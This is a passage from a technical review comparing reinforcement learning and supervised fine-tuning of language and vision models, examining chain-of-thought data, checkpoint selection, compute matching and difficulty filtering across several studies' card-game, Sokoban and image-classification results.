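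The test with all face cards at 12 isolates this effect. Like the test with all of them at 5, it replaces 10 with one new value, but 12 is above the training range. After SFT with varied rules, Qwen solved 71% of hands when face cards counted as 5 and 9% when they counted as 12. Hands with 12s don't seem much harder in themselves, because the model with CoT and varied rules solved 93% and 90% in the same two tests.

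The difficulty shift in Chu and colleagues' rule test thus matters far more than one would expect from the small change in numbers. With varied rules, Qwen follows a new rule well enough to solve 71% of hands, but on the original test alone, it would appear to have memorized its training rule.

With the face cards at 11, 12 and 13, CoT demonstrations raised Qwen's accuracy from 6% to 86% without any variation in the rules, and to 89% with it. An answer-only model has to write the first number and operation of its formula before it has worked out the rest. A model that reasons in writing can try 13 × 2, find that it doesn't lead to a solution, and try something else. It can also use the addition and multiplication it learned in pretraining, which cover numbers well above 10.

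The missing reasoning probably limited both RL and SFT in Chu and colleagues' experiment. Their RL model solved only 15% of text hands under this rule, even with five attempts, while Lin and colleagues' RL models solved 80% with Qwen and 76% with Llama in one attempt. The two studies used different models and training set-ups, so we can't attribute the whole difference to reasoning. But the difference is more than 60 points, much larger than the 11.6-point gap between RL and SFT in the original experiment.

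### CoT under a single rule

Lin and colleagues emphasize the combination of CoT and varied rules, which had the best scores in most tests. But CoT without varied rules is more informative for comparing RL with SFT, because both models then trained under the same fixed rule and reasoned in writing. The table shows the lead of CoT SFT over RL in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
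| Face cards at 5 | +10 | +4 |
| Face cards at 7 | +3 | +10 |
| Face cards at 12 | +3 | +11 |
| Face cards at 11, 12 and 13 | +6 | +10 |
| Numbers from 14 to 19 | +11 | +15 |
| Five cards | +4 | −19 |

These SFT models followed a new card rule even though the prompt stayed fixed during training. This is a direct counterexample to the slogan, and varied training rules can't explain it because the models had seen only one rule. The reasoning in the demonstrations may explain it instead. If the demonstrations begin by working out what each card is worth, the model may learn to copy the values from the prompt rather than go straight from the cards to a formula.

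Llama's result on five-card hands is the clear exception. Llama solved 37% of them after RL, compared with 18% after CoT SFT and 23% after CoT SFT with varied rules. Five cards allow many more formulas than four, so RL may have helped by teaching Llama to search for longer. Qwen scored between 22% and 29% after all three methods, and its lowest score came after RL.

### Renamed commands in Sokoban

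CoT was less effective against frozen prompts in Sokoban. Lin and colleagues trained models on a 6-by-6 grid with one box. They tested them on three new sets of names for the directions, such as the numbers 1 to 4, and on three harder versions with a larger grid, a second box or both. The table gives the average for each group of three tests, in percent.

| Training | Qwen, ID | Qwen, renamed | Qwen, harder | Llama, ID | Llama, renamed | Llama, harder |
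|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT | 98 | 0 | 39 | 92 | 0 | 30 |
| Answer-only SFT, varied names | 91 | 88 | 32 | 91 | 88 | 26 |
| CoT SFT | 100 | 58 | 46 | 99 | 32 | 47 |
| CoT SFT, varied names | 100 | 98 | 57 | 99 | 96 | 52 |
| Warm start, then RL | 90 | 67 | 27 | 43 | 19 | 8 |

Training with varied names almost completely solved the renaming problem but made the models slightly worse at harder puzzles, so the two shifts again needed different remedies. With CoT alone, Llama still sometimes used the old commands, scoring 32% in the fake environment, where only the old names counted.

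When neither method had trained on varied command names, Qwen scored 67% on renamed commands after RL and 58% after CoT SFT. Most of that gap came from the set of names that mixed symbols, a digit and a letter, on which RL scored 55% and CoT SFT 22%. RL therefore kept some of its advantage on changed instructions even when the SFT model also wrote out its reasoning.

The Llama comparison is weak evidence about transfer, because RL reached only 43% on the puzzles it trained on. The reward may have been partly responsible, since it gave full credit only for the expert's move, and several moves can be equally good in Sokoban. Lin and colleagues also didn't try RL with varied names, which would presumably have helped RL too. So their full recipe had an advantage over RL in its prompts, much as RL had an advantage over SFT in the original card study.

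The Sokoban results also bear on street navigation. The new rule there changed little more than the names of the commands, and the SFT model kept using the old names, as expected if its training prompts never varied. Training on prompts with varied action names would be a simple test of whether the model could still navigate.

### Where the demonstrations come from

Lin and colleagues argue that their recipe matches RL without exploration or reward design. This is true only of the student model, because the SFT data consists of successes from a teacher that had already explored both tasks under a reward. The results show that SFT can pass a transferable skill from one model to another, but not whether demonstrations from a source without RL on the task would work as well.

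Besides including reasoning, the CoT data could contain up to 16 correct responses per prompt, while the answer-only data had one. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examines a similar imbalance in text models, where an RL run reinforces many correct answers to the same question but SFT datasets often contain only one. Matching the number of correct sampled answers between the two methods greatly improved SFT's generalization. The workshop version of the study reports that the source of the answers also mattered, with a carefully mixed dataset doing much better than answers from a larger model alone.

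Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a text model, on the same set of about 20,000 mathematics questions with three different kinds of answer: long reasoning followed by a step-by-step summary, the same summary without the reasoning, and solutions written by people. A fourth dataset had long reasoning about Countdown, a game much like the card game, in which players use given numbers to reach a target number. The benchmarks test competition mathematics (AIME24), programming (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval). Scores are in percent.

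| Training answers | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and summary | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Summary only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning, Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

SFT on long reasoning improved programming by 17.6 points, whereas SFT on human solutions to the same questions reduced it, so comparing RL only with the latter would wrongly suggest that SFT itself damages programming ability. Even training on Countdown improved programming and science, probably because the demonstrations contain habits such as checking a result and backtracking after a dead end. But Countdown training slightly lowered the score for following instructions, the ability that a changed card rule tests most directly. The benefit of SFT also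 depended on the model. Qwen3-1.7B gained little or lost accuracy after training on the same mathematics data.

Ren and colleagues blame the poor results of the human solutions on their quality, because many are short and skip steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) suggests a different cause. It compares human-written solutions with reasoning from models, including on Countdown, and finds that the models' reasoning was often better training material even when every final answer was wrong. One explanation it offers is that a model's text is closer to what the student would have written itself, and is easier to learn from. Lin and colleagues' teacher and their Qwen student belong to the same model family, but Llama learned about as well from the same demonstrations, so a shared family was not essential there.

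The choice of teacher can also affect how well students generalize, even when the reasoning they learn from is correct. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared students trained on solutions to the same problems from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. The DeepSeek-R1 students reached a much lower training loss but generalized worse. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning branched into many alternatives, while gpt-oss-120b's moved more directly towards an answer. Removing the solutions with the most branching improved the DeepSeek-R1 students by 3.6% on average over five benchmarks. Lin and colleagues used one teacher per task, so their CoT scores might have been higher or lower with a different teacher.

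The size of the effect of reasoning itself is uncertain because so many other properties change with it. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the research in general in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, noting that longer reasoning also changes the token budget and often the teacher. The effect of varied rules is easier to interpret because Lin and colleagues changed little else in the answer-only data.

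### What varied prompts can't fix in images

Lin and colleagues used no images, and their frozen-prompt hypothesis fits the image results less well. Under this hypothesis, SFT teaches a model to ignore whatever stays constant in training. In the visual card test, suit colour stayed constant, and the model should ignore colour. If SFT had taught it only this, accuracy on red cards should have been as high as on black ones. The drop on red cards probably has more to do with the SFT model's difficulty reading cards at all, which varying the rules in the prompt would not fix.

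Training on written reasoning has also had mixed results on image tasks. Tan and colleagues' CoT demonstrations helped the 7B model combine operations in new counting questions, but on the new geometry collection the model did far worse after CoT SFT than after RL alone. An image version of Lin and colleagues' experiment would need to record how often each model reads the cards correctly, so that misreading a king doesn't count as a failure to follow the rule.

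## How much depends on which checkpoints are compared?

In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, accuracy under changed instructions usually rose early in answer-only SFT and then collapsed. Testing only the final checkpoint would miss the early rise. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, argue that the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" came from comparisons of this kind. In their view, the model first gains OOD ability during SFT and then loses it, and RL mostly recovers what was lost.

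They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the model Chu and colleagues had used, and Qwen2.5-7B, a text model. The tasks were the card game, street navigation and a matrix problem, in which the models learned to compute a matrix's rank and then had to compute determinants. All the inputs were text, so the experiments didn't test forgetting in the vision encoder.

### The rise and fall during SFT

At checkpoint 10 of Llama's SFT on cards, about 80% of its answers broke the required format, and it solved no hands under the new rule. By checkpoint 30, only 1% broke the format and accuracy had reached 10%. Accuracy then rose more slowly, peaking at 17.5% at checkpoint 140. Much of the early rise thus came from learning to write answers the verifier could parse.

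After that, accuracy under the new rule declined, while the loss on familiar hands kept falling and accuracy on them kept rising. A developer who watched only familiar hands would have missed the decline. The loss on hands under the new rule is also a poor guide, because it was lowest around checkpoint 30 and rose while accuracy was still improving. Jin and colleagues think the loss rose because the model was already becoming more likely to count a king as 10, while accuracy improved because the model had become better at finding a formula when it did use the new value.

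*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, gives exact card-game figures for the best SFT checkpoint, the last SFT checkpoint, and the model after RL from that last checkpoint. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 234 test hands.

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | Last SFT checkpoint | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 41 hands (17.5%) | 21 hands (9.0%) | 36 hands (15.4%) |
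| Qwen | 46 hands (19.7%) | 40 hands (17.1%) | 46 hands (19.7%) |

The ranking of RL and SFT depends on which SFT checkpoint is used. Llama's accuracy after RL is 6.4 points higher than at the last SFT checkpoint but 2.1 points lower than at the best one.

However, Llama's lead over the RL model at its best checkpoint is only five hands. Between checkpoints 60 and 150, its accuracy varied between 13.3% and 17.5%, averaging 15.6%. With 234 hands, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the maximum at checkpoint 140 may be a lucky result on a plateau. The RL model's 15.4% is almost equal to the plateau's average. The decline to 9.0% is too large to dismiss as luck. Qwen's loss and recovery are each six hands, which is weak evidence of either.

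The peak also came early in only some runs. On cards, Llama peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and Qwen at 120 of 800. On the other two tasks, Llama peaked at 45 of 60 and 50 of 140, but Qwen peaked at 95 of 100 and 650 of 800, close to the point where RL began.

### RL from eighteen starting points

For Llama on the card task, Jin and colleagues ran PPO separately from the untrained model and from each of 17 SFT checkpoints, up to checkpoint 1,600. Each run took four H100 GPUs about 24 hours, so all 18 runs took roughly 1,700 GPU-hours. This explains why most researchers start RL from a single checkpoint.

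RL improved accuracy under the new rule only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. The starting points in this range were 100 apart, so 420 is probably where the lines on the graph cross. Even then, RL generally did not exceed the best accuracy SFT had reached earlier, and it lowered accuracy on familiar hands.

Jin and colleagues attribute the window to how often the model's answers earn a reward, because PPO gets little training signal when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. They estimate the suitable rate from accuracy on familiar hands, which was about 40% to 80% within Llama's window.

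This idea is plausible at the extremes, but it fits poorly with their own second sweep, which repeated the experiment with Qwen and GRPO from 16 SFT checkpoints. The table groups these runs and averages the results under the new rule.

| SFT checkpoints | Familiar hands before RL | New rule before RL | New rule after RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 | 20–32% | 18.2% | 15.7% | −2.6 |
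| 400 to 700 | 32–35% | 15.9% | 18.2% | +2.2 |
| 800 to 1,100 | 47–57% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.5 |
| 1,200 to 1,600 | 61–68% | 15.1% | 9.6% | −5.6 |

RL raised accuracy in all eight runs from checkpoints 400 to 1,100 and lowered it in all five runs from later checkpoints. This pattern probably isn't due to chance, although most of the individual differences could be. Qwen therefore also has a window in which RL helps, but its position contradicts the 40% to 80% estimate. RL helped at 32% to 35%, below the estimated minimum, and lowered accuracy the most at 61% to 68%, well inside the estimated range.

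A small calculation makes the problem clearer. The GRPO runs sampled four answers per prompt. If each answer has a one-third chance of being correct, the probability that a group contains both correct and wrong answers is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^4 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.79$$

With a two-thirds chance, the probability is the same. Real hands differ in difficulty, which lowers both figures, but the symmetry suggests that the model had about as much contrast to learn from at 67% as at 33%. Something else must explain why RL helped in one case and hurt in the other. The late checkpoints may have relied so heavily on the old card values that RL on the old rule only strengthened that reliance.

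The Qwen sweep also complicates the claim that SFT forgets and RL recovers. Accuracy fell only a little between checkpoint 400 and the end of SFT, and the largest loss in the table happened during RL.

(Eight of the sixteen figures that the paper gives for familiar hands after RL equal 1.025 times the figure before RL and don't correspond to a whole number of hands. They may not be direct measurements. The figures used in the table above all correspond to whole hands.)

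Jin and colleagues also link RL's recovery to problems with several right answers, and forgetting to rotations in the model's weight matrices.

### A check on broader benchmarks

To see whether the pattern held outside small games, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data from Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The OOD score averages six benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. It fell from 55.26 to 51.11 during SFT and rose to 54.64 after RL, recovering 85% of the loss. For the 3B model, the score fell from 46.36 to 41.98 and then rose to 43.57, recovering 36% of the loss.

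The paper labels the first score in each series as the OOD maximum. Both scores come from the model before any fine-tuning, since they appear elsewhere in the paper under "base" or checkpoint 0. The experiment therefore shows the model losing existing abilities and partly recovering them, rather than the rise and then fall in OOD accuracy that SFT produced on cards.

The average also hides differences between the benchmarks. On instruction following, the 7B model fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT and was at 52.3 after RL, so RL recovered almost none of the loss. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, RL raised the score to 71.4, above the original model's 67.1. These scores are consistent with a sample of 70 questions. If so, the gain over the original model is only three questions, which is weak evidence against the claim that RL only restores lost performance.

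A smaller sweep with the 3B model also supports the idea of a window. RL improved scores on all four benchmarks the paper reports for the sweep when it started from SFT checkpoint 600 or 1,400, but on none of them when it started from checkpoint 2,400.

RL without SFT did much worse. After 400 steps of GRPO, the 7B model's safety score had dropped from 74.5 to 6.5, and its score on GPQA, a science test, had dropped from 33.9 to 15.2. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of competence at the start. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. A score well below that suggests the model often no longer gave answers the scoring program could read.

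### When SFT goes on too long

RL can also start too late, as with the over-trained image-navigation checkpoint that Chu and colleagues could not rescue. The model kept answering with compass directions, as would be expected, because PPO trained only under the compass rule, which rewarded those answers and never encouraged "left" or "right". RL can preserve or strengthen a model's habit of reading the list of permitted actions, but training under a single rule gives the model little opportunity to relearn that habit once it is lost.

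Over-training can also do harm that isn't visible before RL begins. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter text model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then applied the same GRPO training to both versions.

| SFT | Mathematics before RL | Mathematics after RL | OOD before RL | OOD after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
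| 32 passes | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |

The model with more SFT was slightly better on both measures before RL and worse on both afterwards. It assigned so much probability to its top next token that it rarely sampled any other, which left RL with few alternatives to compare. Averaging its weights with those of the original model, and completely resetting some of them, lowered its scores before RL but raised its OOD score after RL to 15.3.

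RL also raised this model's scores on OOD benchmarks well above their SFT levels, which it did not do for Llama on the card task. Part of that gain may come from better answer formatting, because the model scored below 8% on GPQA before RL, far worse than guessing. In a second experiment, with Qwen3-8B and tool use, OOD accuracy after RL was almost the same whether RL started from the moderate SFT checkpoint (60.3) or the over-trained one (59.9).

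Other groups have also found that checkpoints can rank differently before and after RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that the model with the best score after SFT is typically not the best after RL. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate screens, different runs started RL after one to five passes of SFT. The run with one pass had a lower reward at first but ended with the highest. For *SignalReasoner* (2026), a model for wireless-signal problems, the developers started RL from an intermediate checkpoint because the final one gave worse results.

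The damage isn't inevitable, though. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started RL from SFT checkpoints between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. Results improved sharply up to 2,000 steps and then stayed level, even though the 4,000-step checkpoint had almost memorized its SFT data. In that study, SFT taught separate skills and RL trained the model to combine them. The model probably still made mistakes it could learn from on these new problems, which would not have happened if RL had repeated the SFT task.

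### Who could have picked the best checkpoint?

Jin and colleagues found the best SFT checkpoint by measuring accuracy under the changed rule, which a developer preparing for an unknown change could not do. Their result shows that SFT alone can reach about the same accuracy as SFT followed by RL, which is evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorize. But it does not show that a developer using SFT would have stopped at that checkpoint, and the signals available during training would have led them to continue.

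RL's starting point may be easier to choose, because the proposed window is defined by accuracy on familiar hands, which a developer can measure. But the limits differed between Llama and Qwen. Someone who applied Llama's range of 40% to 80% to Qwen could have chosen a checkpoint from which RL halved accuracy under the new rule.

The comparison is also uneven because it uses the best of many SFT checkpoints but the last checkpoint of each RL run. Jin and colleagues mention that continuing RL eventually lowered accuracy on both familiar and new hands, so choosing the best checkpoint from each RL run as well might have put RL ahead.

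Lin and colleagues treated the methods more equally by using the reported tests to choose a checkpoint for each. But this favours a method whose accuracy fluctuates, since one of its checkpoints is more likely to score well by chance. It also favours a method whose accuracy peaks and then collapses, which could include answer-only SFT. Their reported scores therefore show what each method can reach when its checkpoint is chosen using the test results.

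*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead chooses its RL checkpoints by accuracy on familiar tasks. This avoids using the OOD test to select checkpoints, but when Llama was trained with SFT on the card task, the same rule would have favoured a late checkpoint that had lost much of its OOD accuracy.

A better procedure would choose the checkpoint under one rule change, such as counting face cards as 7, and report results under another, such as counting them as 5. Both methods would get the same help in choosing a checkpoint, and the reported test would use a rule that played no part in that choice.

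The comparison by Chu and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem than it may seem, because both methods started from the same checkpoint and the paper plots accuracy throughout the rest of training. It shows whether more SFT or RL is the better next step from that checkpoint. But the curves begin after the first round of SFT, so they would not show a rise in accuracy during that round. If accuracy had already peaked before the shared checkpoint, we could expect more SFT to lower it further, and some of RL's gain could be recovery of accuracy lost in the first round.

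### Equal compute, equal steps or equal answers

Researchers also have to decide how much training each method gets. Each way of making the amounts equal leaves something else unequal.

| What is equal | Example | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Chu and colleagues | SFT trains on about three times as many further tokens in the card game |
| Training steps | Shen and colleagues | RL learns from eight answers per prompt and SFT from one |
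| Number of sampled answers | *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* | SFT needs a source of many correct answers |
| Neither steps nor computation | Lin and colleagues | 15 passes for SFT and 100 for RL, with the best checkpoint chosen from each |

Comparing methods at equal computation favors SFT while more training improves its OOD accuracy, but makes SFT look worse once that accuracy has peaked. Llama's OOD accuracy on cards plateaued by about checkpoint 60 and had fallen more than 40% below that level by checkpoint 1,100. Giving SFT a third of the computation might therefore have improved its OOD result.

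*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* found that SFT could even generalize better than RL when the number of sampled answers was equal. Matching that number is a sensible way to compare what the two methods learn from successful answers, but it leaves out the compute used to generate them, which is part of the RL run.

Stopping SFT too early can also make a comparison unfair. Ren and colleagues point out that some comparisons gave SFT only a few passes through the data. With long written reasoning, accuracy on other tasks can dip at first and recover later, so a short run may end when that accuracy is at its lowest.

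### Learning rates, trainable weights and repeated runs

A checkpoint's number means little without the learning rate, because a higher rate changes the model more at each step and may bring the peak sooner. Jin and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ for SFT, while Lin and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL. Different rates are reasonable, but each method then needs its own search. Chu and colleagues report such searches only for image cards, and they judged the settings by accuracy on familiar hands, which may not identify the best setting for transfer.

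The choice of which weights to train matters for a similar reason. Jin and colleagues updated the full model, as did Chu and colleagues, while Lu and colleagues used LoRA. LoRA may slow or reduce forgetting, so a peak found with full fine-tuning may occur at a different point with LoRA, or not at all.

Finally, two runs with the same settings can end differently. The Qwen sweep gives some idea of the variation. Checkpoints 800 and 900 solved almost the same share of familiar hands, 46.6% and 47.9%, but after RL they scored 19.7% and 15.0% under the new rule. The small test accounts for some of this gap, and the extra SFT may too. Still, the 4.7-point gap is larger than RL's gains of 3.0 and 3.5 points under the new rule in the original card experiments. Jin and colleagues say that checks with different random seeds support their conclusions, but their sweep tables give only one result for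 each starting checkpoint. Without several runs from each, it is hard to tell where the recovery window begins and ends.

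## Does RL transfer better because it skips the hardest examples?

The comparisons so far usually used the same training examples for both methods, but the methods may not have learned from the same ones. SFT learns from every example, whereas GRPO learns nothing from an example when all the answers it samples get the same score. In a 2026 paper at CVPR, a computer vision conference, Lu and colleagues argue that RL transfers better mainly because of this filtering. They also propose an alternative that takes less compute: delete the hardest examples, then run ordinary SFT.

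### When a group of answers gives no update

Lu and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt, and GRPO's advantage depends on the difference between each answer's reward and the group's mean. This difference is zero when all eight answers are wrong (0 − 0) or all eight are right (1 − 1), so the prompt then affects the model only through the KL penalty.

When a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The last column is the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages.

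| Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | | 0 |

A group with only one correct answer still has two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group, so GRPO's filter is more like a cut-off than a gradual preference for medium difficulty.

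The cut-off can remove a lot of data. In a language-model run with 16 answers per prompt, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that every answer was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end. The examples removed also change as the model learns. When Chaudhry (2026) trained a text model on number puzzles of mixed difficulty in *Is it RL or Data?*, the share of groups whose answers all received the same reward rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25.

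All this assumes that the verifier marks answers only as right or wrong. Suppose instead that the reward is a box's IoU with the target, and that four of eight boxes score 0.1 and four score 0.3. All of them miss the usual threshold of 0.5, but the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for four right and four wrong answers under a right-or-wrong reward. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, trained Qwen2.5-VL with an IoU reward to find objects that suit a person's stated intention. They explicitly removed examples without a correct box so that RL would not train on differences among wrong answers.

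### SFT on easy, medium and hard examples

Lu and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on two tasks, classification and grounding. For classification, they trained on 100 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet categories. They tested on new ImageNet photographs, artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A). For grounding, they trained on 10,000 phrases from RefCOCO. The OOD tests were Ref-L4, without the images it shares with COCO, and Lisa, the set of indirect descriptions that Shen and colleagues had also used.

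Lu and colleagues first gave each model brief full fine-tuning on 400 examples, then had it answer each remaining example eight times. They classed an example as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. To count as right, a label had to match the reference exactly and a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5. For the 7B model, 13.5% of the ImageNet examples and 5.6% of the RefCOCO examples were hard. About half of each set was easy, so at the start GRPO would skip more examples for being too easy than for being too hard.

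The researchers then cut all three subsets to the size of the smallest and ran SFT on each for 100 steps. The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Model | Training examples | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO (ID) | Ref-L4 | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Easy | −0.42 | −0.51 | +1.36 | +0.73 | +0.97 | −0.06 |
| 3B | Medium | +3.74 | −1.38 | +1.00 | +1.01 | +0.16 | −0.12 |
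| 3B | Hard | +4.54 | −9.34 | −5.04 | −0.19 | −1.34 | −3.50 |
| 7B | Easy | +0.96 | +2.05 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +1.48 | +1.57 |
| 7B | Medium | +7.26 | +1.35 | +1.36 | +2.01 | +2.07 | +1.14 |
| 7B | Hard | +7.08 | −14.07 | −6.20 | +1.50 | +0.43 | −0.97 |

On classification, training on hard examples clearly hurt transfer. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by 7.08 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 14.07 points on ImageNet-R, while training on medium examples raised both. The two runs differed very little on ImageNet, so testing on ImageNet alone would not have revealed the harm.

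The effects on grounding are much smaller. The 7B model improved slightly on Ref-L4 after training on hard phrases, and the only sizeable loss was the 3B model's 3.50-point drop on Lisa. So the evidence for the filter comes mainly from image classification, a task that Chu and colleagues did not use.

Some of the drop in classification accuracy may also come from new categories rather than new kinds of picture. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Lu and colleagues restrict the ImageNet test to the 100 training categories but don't mention doing so for ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A. If those tests included other categories, a model that had learned to answer with one of its 100 training labels would misclassify the images in them. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when their SFT model learned to classify flowers and became worse at classifying pets.

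### Filtered SFT against GRPO

In the main comparison, ordinary SFT and GRPO had access to all the examples. One other SFT run trained only on medium examples, to imitate GRPO's filter, and another trained on easy and medium ones. Every run lasted 600 steps. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
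| 3B | Starting model | 60.51 | 31.94 | 73.45 | 64.84 | 57.69 |
| 3B | SFT | 54.22 | 34.63 | 73.26 | 63.87 | 56.50 |
| 3B | GRPO | 57.66 | 35.16 | 74.54 | 65.86 | 58.31 |
| 3B | SFT, medium | 60.14 | 37.61 | 74.05 | 64.29 | 59.02 |
| 3B | SFT, easy and medium | 61.74 | 37.25 | 73.85 | 64.90 | 59.44 |
| 7B | Starting model | 57.32 | 41.13 | 69.25 | 68.70 | 59.10 |
| 7B | SFT | 49.58 | 39.14 | 72.15 | 69.60 | 57.62 |
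| 7B | GRPO | 51.38 | 43.65 | 71.60 | 71.29 | 59.48 |
| 7B | SFT, medium | 55.79 | 42.49 | 73.20 | 70.14 | 60.41 |
| 7B | SFT, easy and medium | 55.90 | 44.57 | 73.40 | 70.51 | 61.10 |

(The paper prints 62.10 as the last average, but the four scores average 61.10. The lead over GRPO is therefore about 1.6 points, not 2.6.)

Both kinds of filtered SFT did better than GRPO on average, mostly because of their classification results. GRPO still scored highest on Lisa at both model sizes. With the 3B model, GRPO led ordinary SFT by 1.6 points across the two grounding tests, and training SFT on medium examples closed only 0.6 points of that gap.

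RL outperformed SFT here mostly by doing less harm to the starting model's accuracy. GRPO's average over the four tests was only 0.4 points above the starting model's for 7B and 0.6 points for 3B. Every kind of training lowered the 7B model's accuracy on ImageNet-R, and GRPO lowered it by 5.9 points.

The ImageNet-R results also fit this explanation poorly. If RL transfers well because it learns only from medium-difficulty examples, it should do about as well as SFT on such examples, but GRPO scored 4.4 points lower with the 7B model and 2.5 points lower with the 3B model. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to unstable training, since GRPO's accuracy on ImageNet-R dropped sharply between steps 300 and 400. They may be right, but then a good part of the gap depends on when the GRPO run stopped.

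Too much training on medium examples can also hurt transfer. The 7B model gained 1.35 points on ImageNet-R after the 100-step run, but after 600 steps on medium examples it was 1.5 points below its starting score. Because those examples make up only 37.5% of the set, the longer run went through them about 2.7 times, while ordinary SFT used each example once.

### How much hard data it takes

Lu and colleagues also added hard examples back in small proportions. With 5% hard examples, the 7B model scored 3.74 points lower on ImageNet-R and 2.51 lower on ImageNet-A than with none. With the full set, which had 13.5% hard examples, it scored 6.32 and 5.43 points lower. If the training set stayed the same size, the 5% amounted to fewer than 500 photographs, and they caused more than half of the full set's drop on ImageNet-R.

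To explain this, the researchers measured gradient norms, which show how strongly training examples push the model's weights to change. Hard examples had much larger norms than the others throughout training. This is expected because SFT produces larger gradients for reference answers to which the model assigns low probability, and hard examples are the ones whose reference answer the model missed eight times.

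However, large gradients alone are not enough to ruin transfer. The hard RefCOCO phrases also had the largest gradient norms in their set, but training on them hurt transfer only a little.

### Full fine-tuning, another model and more data

Most of these runs used LoRA, but Lu and colleagues repeated the classification experiment in other settings. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-R. MiniCPM-V-4 is a VLM from a different developer, and the larger set has 100,000 photographs from 200 categories.

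| Setting | SFT | GRPO | SFT, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, all weights trained | 34.99 | 50.61 | 45.03 |
| 7B, all weights trained | 28.38 | 46.68 | 46.84 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 48.56 | 56.70 | 59.72 |
| 3B, 100,000 photographs | 59.33 | 65.79 | 70.09 |
| 7B, 100,000 photographs | 63.16 | 66.19 | 66.94 |

Filtering helped SFT every time, so the benefit is unlikely to be an accident of one model or one small dataset. The rows with all weights trained matter most for the original dispute because Chu and colleagues also trained all weights. Ordinary SFT roughly halved the 7B model's starting score of 57.32, and GRPO lowered it by more than 10 points. With the 3B model, filtering recovered only about two thirds of GRPO's lead over SFT, so something besides filtering probably helped GRPO.

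Filtered SFT has considerable practical advantages. For the 7B model, GRPO took 4.9 times as long as filtered SFT on ImageNet and 3.2 times as long on RefCOCO, even when the SFT time includes sampling the eight answers for the filter. The filter also helped SFT on visual mathematics problems with written reasoning.

### Hard examples or bad labels?

An example that the model gets wrong eight times may be difficult, or it may have a bad label. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a picture of a restaurant table may be labeled "menu", and a model that answers "plate" is marked wrong every time. Lu and colleagues describe the hard cases as often noisy or ambiguous.

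Sorting by difficulty concentrates such errors. If 2% of the training labels are wrong and the model never guesses those labels, all the errors are in the hard subset, where they make up 2/13.5, or about 15%, of the examples. SFT trains on all the wrong labels, whereas GRPO rewards one only if the model produces it.

Whether hard examples do harm because they are difficult or because they are mislabeled, the practical advice is to leave them out. If difficulty is the cause, the gap between RL and SFT should persist on clean data, but if bad labels are the cause, correcting them should shrink it. One test would be to check the labels of the roughly 1,300 hard photographs and run SFT separately on the correctly and incorrectly labeled ones. In the card game, where the reference formulas used as labels are correct, SFT still lost accuracy under the changed rule.

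### Is the filter the reason?

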